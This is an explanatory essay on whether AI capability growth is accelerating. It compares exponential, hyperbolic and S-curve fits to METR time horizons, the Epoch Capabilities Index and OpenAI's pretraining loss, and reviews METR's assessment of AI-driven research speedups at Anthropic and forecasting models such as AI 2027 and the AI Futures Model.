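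METR extended the suite in its capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

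The update also included work that requires judgement, where AI did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore applies to work with checkable results, and progress on other work could follow a different curve.

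### Testing the rival curves

The table extends several curves for twelve months from Opus 4.5's 293 minutes in November 2025. These projections can be compared with GPT-6 Astra's reading of a working week, or about 40 hours.

| Curve | Doubling time | Time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, trend since 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours |
| Exponential, trend since 2023 | 131 days | 34 hours |
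| Exponential, trend for 2024 and 2025 | 3.5 months | 53 hours |
| Exponential, fastest recent estimate | 3 months | 78 hours |
| Hyperbola | 3.5 months at first, then 10% less each time | 77 hours |
| S-curve with its inflection in June 2025 | none | below about 3.5 hours |

A single exponential fitted to time horizons since 2019 is much too slow to match recent models. When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, that curve fitted better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but models released since then have risen above it. In January 2026, Cotra expected a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year and gave only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. By March she considered her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

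The S-curve did worse. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted it to METR's measurements of 15 leading models, the last released on 19 November 2025. They found an inflection point, where growth begins to slow, on 6 June 2025. A curve of this type reaches half its final height at the inflection point. METR's measurements on either side of that date were 92 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, which implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours. METR had already published a measurement above that ceiling, for Opus 4.5, in December 2025, several weeks before the paper came out.

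Ge and colleagues fitted the curve by minimising the squared error in minutes. A 20% error therefore counts 3,600 times as much for a two-hour time horizon as for a two-minute one, so the fit depends almost entirely on the newest models. Those models' time horizons had risen in nearly a straight line for about a year, as the middle of an S-curve does. The curve seemed to fit very well, with a typical error of about 5 minutes compared with 18 for METR's exponential. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon, so a 20% error counts equally for old and new models.

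A second model in the paper multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering. Their inflection points are in November 2024 and June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until early July 2026 and then begins to level off.

Both forecasts were too low well before July 2026. If the time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 and doubled every seven months, it would reach just under seven hours by July 2026. Opus 4.6 had probably passed that level in February, and the November update shows no levelling off since then.

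The two-part model still shows that when several technologies each follow an S-curve and their effects multiply, overall progress can look exponential for as long as new technologies keep arriving. Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they accept that exponential growth could continue. The data so far count against their dates but provide little evidence about what would happen if the breakthroughs stopped.

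The hyperbola in the table overshoots by about a factor of two. Some forecasters expect a curve like this because they think an AI system that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A reader of Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* objected that a junior programmer who can finish multi-week tasks alone can't necessarily lead a project lasting years. Much steeper versions have clearly failed. One commenter read the superexponential line in the AI 2027 scenario as predicting an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, but Opus 4.6 reached only about one hour in February 2026.

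### Why the data can't separate the curves

A twofold overshoot isn't enough to reject a mild hyperbola, because the measurements are so uncertain. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 covers 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at the recent pace. The curves are also hard to tell apart, since the table shows the hyperbola and the exponential with a three-month doubling time differing by only an hour after a year.

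Uncertainty about how long tasks take people affects the level of the curve much more than its slope. If METR overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every time horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be correct. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways and found that doubling times never changed by more than 10%. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the time horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

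The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled participants. If it did, their measured lengths would be too short, and the true time horizon would be growing faster than the measured one.

Whether growth is still speeding up also depends on which version of the test the earlier figures come from. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. November's figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) would continue that decline. On the revised tasks, however, the doubling time for 2024 and 2025 was already about 3.5 months, so the pace has hardly changed.

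At the recent pace, the time horizon has doubled about nine times since the start of 2024. Li and colleagues' ideal observer also needed nine doublings to recognise a hyperbola with ε = 0.39, but it knew the starting rate and measured every improvement perfectly. A hyperbola that steep would have cut the doubling time by about 90% over nine doublings, which clearly hasn't happened. If each doubling took 97% as long as the last, the doubling time would have fallen by only 24%, which could easily go undetected in these data.

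### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the problem of a test becoming too easy, because harder benchmarks can take over as models master the easier ones. Epoch AI fits a logistic curve to each benchmark:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores rise with capability. All these values are fitted together to match the known scores. The data cover roughly 50 benchmarks and 200 models, but most models have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks.

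A straight line on this index means exponential growth in the odds of a correct answer, just as a steady rise in a chess player's Elo rating means exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent. Suppose α is 1. A model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty scores 27%, a model three units better than that scores 88%, and another three units bring the score to 99.3%. The second gain is smaller in percentage points, but each gain multiplies the odds by about 20. The index also correlates well with the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so the straight line and the steep exponential largely show the same progress on different scales.

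The essay on capability scales adds that the spacing of the index comes from the choice of a logistic curve. A curve with straight segments fits the benchmark scores almost equally well. Switching to it would leave the ranks and the broad trend much the same, but a comparison such as "twice as large a jump as last year's" depends on an assumption that can't be tested against the data. Pretraining loss, which OpenAI tracks, has a more natural scale, but that scale needn't be linear in capability either.

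Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174, which *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. That is 24 points above GPT-5 after 15 months, or about 19 points a year. This suggests some acceleration, but comparing two record-setting models gives a rough estimate at best.

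A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest index scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### What could have bent the curve in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) provides the best evidence for a change of pace around 2024. It compared eight types of curve on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a set of mathematics tests and a programming test called WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This is a stricter comparison than measuring how closely each curve matches the data it was fitted to.

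On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could establish that progress had sped up but not how. The test also provides little evidence about whether an ordinary hyperbola fits the time horizon in hours, because Epoch AI fitted its hyperbola to the logarithm of the time horizon, which makes the curve far steeper.

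WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. But it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change would be hard to detect.

Part of the bend may come from the tests. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the time horizon begins to rise faster at about the point where models move from the first set to the second. If the longer tasks separate models of similar ability more sharply, steady progress would appear to speed up there and stay faster. The essay on capability scales finds a similar pattern in the Epoch index, where benchmarks from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The two measures may therefore share a distortion instead of confirming each other. The essay calls this evidence far from conclusive,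 since real acceleration could produce the same pattern.

If the acceleration is real, the obvious candidate for its cause is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Companies at first used little compute for it, so they could increase the amount many times over at a modest cost. *METR Time Horizons* argues that such increases can't continue once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the compute budget. On a logarithmic axis, the time horizon would follow a straight line, then a steeper one, then one parallel to the first but higher. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would make time horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, putting them permanently about two years ahead of the old trend. The essay predicted the slowdown for 2026 or 2027, and November's doubling time of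 3.6 months shows no sign of it yet.

Spending more on one unusually large training run would lift a single model above the trend, and later models would fall back toward it. If spending kept growing at a faster rate, the trend line would be steeper until the money ran out. A feedback loop strong enough for hyperbolic growth would instead keep shortening the doubling time, even if spending grew no faster than before.

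Todd tried to tell these explanations apart after Mythos was released in spring 2026. The model was roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index, but on Anthropic's internal version it represented about six months of progress in two months. It also cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model. Todd considered a fluke or an unusually large training run the most plausible explanations, and proposed checking whether the next one or two major releases were above trend on Epoch AI's index. Fable 5.2 was above trend, which makes a fluke less likely, but another large training run could also explain it.

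## Evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research

Scores from released models can show that progress has sped up, but they are weak evidence about the cause. In autumn 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, and OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that AI companies usually keep secret. Each acceleration in these data could be a one-time jump, a lasting switch to faster exponential growth, or part of a continuing rise in the growth rate.

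### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

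METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
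| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If this means 80% of the extra speed, then without AI's help Anthropic's models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI raised that pace by about 60%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but it thinks factors other than AI played a part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It found that AI couldn't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

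Readers can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

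Anthropic's own estimates also rose. In April, it estimated that AI was speeding up its research by well under a factor of two. In August, it said publicly that the speedup was significant but not yet twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the August document gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. These estimates all draw on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate sources would be.

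### Reading the new slope

Taken alone, the scores of Anthropic's released models could fit a single jump in spring 2026, when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the rise in index score into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months, from 12 hours to 87. That conversion seems to overstate the time horizon, since GPT-6 Astra's measured time horizon was only about 40 hours in November.

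Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a one-time jump in capability with no change in the pace of progress. Adding the recent internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A jump could still account for part of the acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well. If the steeper slope begins ten weeks after the jump, the ratio is 1.69. On this reading, the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's main estimate.

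nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous commentator on AI, suggested another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's index scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a similar amount. The second acceleration might therefore be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later, rather than the result of AI doing research.

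This would help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers, because the earlier rate would then include OpenAI's faster growth. However, Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break, so the explanation works only if Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning long after first using it. METR saw internal data on this training and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but the supporting evidence is among the material Anthropic removed.

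It is even harder to tell whether the rate is still rising. METR's current trend is about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 before October 2025 if the rate then jumped to 1.9 times its old value. If progress had instead sped up steadily from 1 to 2.8 times the old rate over the following year, the total gain would have been the same, and the two paths would never have been more than about 3.4 points apart. dprkay suspects that the acceleration was about 1.5-fold for much of 2026 and reached twofold only recently, which would look like superexponential growth, but notes that the error bars are very large.

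The assessment therefore supports a faster exponential more than a one-time jump or hyperbolic growth. It is good evidence that something changed at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence about what will happen next.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress is more dramatic than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

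Cotra first separates software from hardware. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to provide all the extra growth. If the two initially grow equally fast, doubling the total growth rate means going from 1 + 1 to 3 + 1, so software progress must triple. If software initially grows twice as fast as compute, 2 + 1 becomes 5 + 1, and software progress must be 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of 2 to 3 because AI may not account for the whole acceleration.

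The second step converts faster software progress into the amount of labour it would require. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. The pace of software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour.

The table shows how much labour the same reasoning requires under other assumptions.

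| Assumption | Labour needed for software progress 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour has two-thirds of the weight, σ = 1 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Equal weights, σ = 1 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| Labour has one-third of the weight, σ = 1 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| Equal weights, σ = 0.71 | 5 | 11 | 22 |
| Equal weights, σ = 0.5 | infinite | impossible | impossible |

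The last row also tests for strong compute bottlenecks. If AI labour did double the speed of software progress, σ must be above 0.5, assuming equal weights.

In the third step, Cotra adds that ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes more and more labour. Suppose software efficiency normally triples each year, returns to research (r) are 1, and software progress suddenly doubles in speed. The required labour starts at four times the normal amount and rises to ten times after five months and 36 times after a year. If r is 2, it reaches only 12 times after a year.

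Cotra estimates a roughly tenfold speedup but calls this very uncertain. At that rate, each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day. This is more useful than having ten times as many researchers, because a larger team would duplicate work and spend time coordinating.

Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12-fold, close to Cotra's estimate, but such reports are poor evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size and framing, and noted how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In an earlier METR experiment, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about the same amount.

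Kwa (2026), also at METR, tried to estimate the gain from data on Anthropic's code output. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If coding originally took half of a researcher's time and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other work is 1, total output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

The result hardly changes for values of σ between 0.5 and 2. If coding and other work are strong complements, researchers should move time away from coding as it gets faster. An eightfold rise in code then implies an even larger speed-up in coding, which frees more time for everything else. If the two are close substitutes, researchers should spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the extra code.

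The quality of the code matters more. If AI mostly speeds up less important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also uses almost twice as many lines to do the same job, it falls further, to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, a quarter of Cotra's.

Differences in timing and scope explain some of the gap. Kwa's calculation covers only coding and ends months before METR's assessment. Anthropic's code output per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026, so a later estimate would probably be higher. Kwa also cites a formula from Greenblatt that gives labour slightly more weight than compute and leaves out Cotra's first step. Under that formula, doubling research speed takes only about 3.5 times as much labour.

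In her last step, Cotra lets the acceleration compound and says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation depends on a rate that keeps rising, whereas METR's main result is a single change of slope.

Starting from a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon could reach infinity within a year only if compounding made each doubling take about 26% less time than the last. On METR's revised tasks, the doubling time has barely changed since 2024. Superintelligence wouldn't require an infinite time horizon, and a loop that has only just become strong would barely show up in past data, but the compounding in Cotra's extrapolation is still an assumption.

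### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. The model's loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In November, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on a fixed sample of its own code.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a fall of 0.156 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 17% more probability, and a fall of 0.022 means about 2% more.

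Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the series as evidence that pre-training can still improve. It had improved very little before 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Almost all of OpenAI's progress during that time came from better reasoning and other post-training.

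Some of the break could come from how it was measured. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. If the published figures don't correct for this, they could understate earlier progress and make the later fall look steeper.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a more ordinary explanation for a real break. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After solving its pretraining problems, OpenAI could apply this accumulated research and quickly move to larger training runs, using computing power it already had.

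The size of the fall is compatible with such a catch-up. A steady decline of roughly 0.05 a year from GPT-3.5 onwards would have brought loss to the same level by November 2026. That pace is more than twice the old slope but less than a third of the new one. A long delay followed by a rapid catch-up could therefore produce a sharp break in the trend without any change in the underlying speed of research.

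AI assistance could also have contributed, since METR found that AI was helping Anthropic at about the same time. But the loss series doesn't show who or what produced the improvements. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could help produce a burst of better training algorithms as early as 2027.

These explanations predict different curves. Delayed research would produce a step, perhaps spread over several models. A catch-up in scale would keep the slope steep until OpenAI had used its spare computing power. If AI assistance is the main cause, the slope should stay steep or become steeper. Nine months of data after the break is too little to choose between the explanations.

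The straightness of the new line isn't evidence of a feedback loop. Under standard scaling laws, loss approaches a floor as a power of effective compute, so equal reductions in loss require ever larger multiples of compute. If loss fell in a straight line all the way to the floor, effective compute would have to grow hyperbolically. This would be just as true of OpenAI's slow line before 2026.

### Why other measures show no such break

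Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. Loss can therefore miss large differences in capability. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. At 15 points a year, that difference is about a year and a half of progress.

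Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's view that part of the difference may come from the years before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat while Anthropic's kept declining. This fits the idea that OpenAI was catching up. But the companies tested their models on different text, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

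In a research note of 5 December, METR considers why neither the Epoch index nor its own METR Capability Index bends when OpenAI's loss does. According to Techkoll, METR hypothesizes that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example to reason through a problem before answering. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while loss hardly changes. OpenAI may have relied more on improving this skill in some years and more on pretraining in others, so that overall capability rose smoothly.

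METR presents this as a possible explanation in an unfinished note, which has had less review than its reports. If it's right, the sevenfold figure greatly overstates how much progress in model capabilities has accelerated. Successive improvements in different parts of training would have kept growth steadily exponential, much as overlapping S-curves can. The explanation wouldn't contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, whose index scores bent earlier, in late 2025.

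### The case against a self-sustaining loop

The futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI helps to improve AI but doubts that this leads to an intelligence explosion. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and calls for better data.

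In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith summarises the argument. OpenAI's data showed that AI could automate only short pieces of research. Because of diminishing returns, each successive gain in capability should speed up research by less, while further progress needs exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that it was, but that each unit of progress had become more expensive.

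METR's assessment weakens Naam's September claim that there was no acceleration, but it doesn't refute his claim that the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Suppose Cotra's entire tenfold gain in labour came from the 29 index points that Anthropic adds in a year at its current pace. With compute and labour weighted equally, research effort would rise 3.2-fold, or about 4% per point. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a self-sustaining loop needs about 15% per point if r is 1, or 8% if r is 2. The average effect is therefore too small even with Cotra's high estimate.

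Averages could be misleading, because a model may become much more useful for research once it can finish whole projects. If the entire gain came from the last ten points, it would be about 12% per point, which is enough at r = 2 but still not at r = 1. Data on how much each new model adds to the speed-up would therefore be more useful than another estimate of the total.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) compares AI research with mathematics, where AI went from making basic errors to solving famous problems within a few years. He argues that AI can improve quickly wherever it can check its results, and that AI research offers many ways to check them, such as measuring loss or perhaps how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game. He expects gains in AI research to make AI better at most other work, just as the Transformer,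 designed for translation, improved AI at other tasks.

One critic replied to Patel that the hard part is choosing a measure that AI can't exploit and building the data to train on. Patel says the people who improve training data are mostly AI researchers, who find better ways to filter or generate it. In a study Patel helped fund, better data explained more of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2026 than better model designs did. This makes automating that work more plausible. But as Kaplan's point about loss shows, even the clearest measure can miss much of a model's capability.

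Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that more capable AI provides much more research labour. The findings also count against economists who expected a compute shortage to cancel most of the benefit of extra labour, although compute could still become a bottleneck later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the details from the public version.

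The argument for an explosion doesn't depend entirely on AI having caused the acceleration. Davidson reasons that if AI contributed little labour, something else made progress easier than expected, and AIs might benefit from that too once they take over the research. This inference is weaker if the cause was a one-time gain from reinforcement learning. Davidson is still unsure whether acceleration will become self-sustaining, but expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even if it doesn't.

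## How forecasting models turn these assumptions into dates

To get a date from a growth curve, a forecaster has to choose where the curve starts, how steeply it bends and what level of capability to forecast. The main forecasting models differ in these choices, and small changes in the choices have moved the dates by years.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model assumes that the effective compute used to train an AI system determines how many tasks it can do. According to *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of the model's results, Davidson's median guess was that training AI to do all cognitive work would take about 10^36 calculations with 2022 algorithms. Training AI to do 20% of the tasks would take about 10,000 times fewer. Davidson based the size of this gap on seven considerations, including how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

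Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes two feedback loops that speed up the crossing: impressive AI attracts investment that pays for larger training runs, and AI does some of the research. But improvements to software and chips become harder to find over time, as in Jones's equation. The model calculates the shape of the growth curve from these opposing effects instead of assuming it.

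Accounts differ on whether the model originally had effective compute growing 2.5-fold or 3.6-fold a year. If growth stayed constant at those rates, crossing the gap would take seven to ten years. With the feedback loops, the median is 2.9 years, and 80% of simulations fall between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median date for full automation is 2043. Setting every input to Davidson's best guess gives a date of about 2040.

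Effective compute actually grew 11- or 12-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to algorithms, whose efficiency tripled each year instead of rising by the forecast 30%. Cotra's earlier forecast, on which Davidson built, based its estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on image recognition research, and Cotra had said this was the part of the forecast she had studied least.

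*Takeoff speeds update* uses newer data and puts full automation at around 2030, with scenarios ranging from 2026 to 2035. Crossing the gap still takes a few years, but most of the acceleration comes at the end. In the central scenario, AI capabilities grow more in the two years around full automation than in the previous decade.

### The finite date in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. They considered that the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. An accompanying forecast estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply.

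One of the forecast's two methods extended METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. It started from 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. In the superexponential version, to which the forecasters gave a weight of about 45%, each doubling took 10% less time than the last. If T₀ is the length of the first doubling and d is the length of each doubling relative to the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite at

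t* = T₀/(1 − d)

With d = 0.9, this is 45 months, and the curve is a hyperbola with ε = 0.15. The forecasters disagreed widely about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need: one chose 1.5 months and another, Eli Lifland, chose ten years. The table shows how long the curve takes to reach each, counting 2,000 working hours a year and excluding any speedup from AI doing research.

| Length of each doubling relative to the last (d) | Months to a 1.5-month time horizon | Months to a ten-year time horizon | Months to infinity |
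|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (exponential) | 45 | 73 | never |
| 95% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 92% | 32 | 42 | 56 |
| 90% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 85% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

The disagreement about the threshold shifts the date by 28 months on the exponential curve, but by only eight months at d = 0.9.

### titotal's critique and the reply

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that the starting level hardly affects the forecast. If the time horizon began at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, it would need 36 more doublings, but the curve would complete them in 44 months and still reach infinity in the 45th.

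*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* argues that the doubling time should depend on how capable AI is, not on the calendar, so someone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If the doubling time is 4.5 months at a time horizon of 15 minutes, it would be about 16 years at 15 nanoseconds, and the horizon would take about 160 years to grow from there to infinity.

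It doesn't explain why d should be 0.9. The forecasters originally set this value without uncertainty, although it largely determines the date. They argued that the delay between training and release was shrinking, but titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument. Both sides consider the recent speed-up in time horizons weak evidence for this particular curve.

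The forecasters rely mainly on two other arguments. First, an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and a curve can reach infinity at a finite level of effective compute only if it grows faster than an exponential. titotal found an infinite time horizon absurd because it seems to describe a task that would take a person forever. The forecasters reply that the AI only has to complete every task people can do, reliably and efficiently enough.

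The reply is correct about the definition, but the argument shows only that the curve must bend somewhere. Ord calls the infinity a coordinate singularity, and growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before it. The forecasters accept that this is conceivable but expect the bend to appear earlier.

The second argument is that long projects depend mostly on planning and correcting mistakes, and that these skills carry over between projects. Extending the time horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years should therefore be easier than extending it from one minute to two, which requires more specialised knowledge. titotal doubted this, partly because AI has far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from. Lifland himself suspects that the effect becomes substantial only at time horizons of weeks to months, which would mean the formula bends too early. The forecasters kept the formula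 because they found no better one that was equally simple, and later raised their median for d to 0.92.

titotal also fitted two superexponential curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. Both matched the data almost equally well, but one became infinite by 2030 while the other reached only a few months. The forecasters agreed with this point. Later measurements don't favour the original version: its doubling time should have fallen to about 2.5 months by November 2026, and METR's trend for the 50% time horizon was still about 3.6 months.

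A separate error made the program overstate how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. At the halfway point to a superhuman coder, the program made research 3.06 times as fast, instead of the 1.87 times Lifland had intended. Correcting this error alone moved the median forecast nine months later. All the corrections and improvements together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

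### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old forecast in December. It divides progress into three stages:

- AI takes over coding. This stage ends with an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.
- AI catches up with the best human researcher in research taste, which makes it a "superhuman AI researcher".
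- AI improves itself until it is far better than people at almost everything.

The model still uses time horizons to estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder would need. It adds experiment compute as an input to research, so faster coding helps less and less as projects run short of chips for experiments. Whether progress then accelerates depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

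With the project's median inputs, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last if research taste were the only thing improving. In 38% of simulations the doublings get shorter, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in AI 2027, where each took about 70% as long as the last. Growing compute can still lead to superintelligence in the other simulations, but more slowly.

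In December 2025, the model gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. Lifland moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages.

Epoch AI's GATE simulates the whole economy. Automation raises output, investment turns some of that output into more computing power, and this allows more automation. Like Davidson's model, GATE starts from an estimate of the training compute that full automation requires. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median inputs lead it to predict that AI able to do almost everything will arrive in 2034. The project adds that neither GATE nor Davidson's model is meant to describe well what happens after AI takes over AI research.

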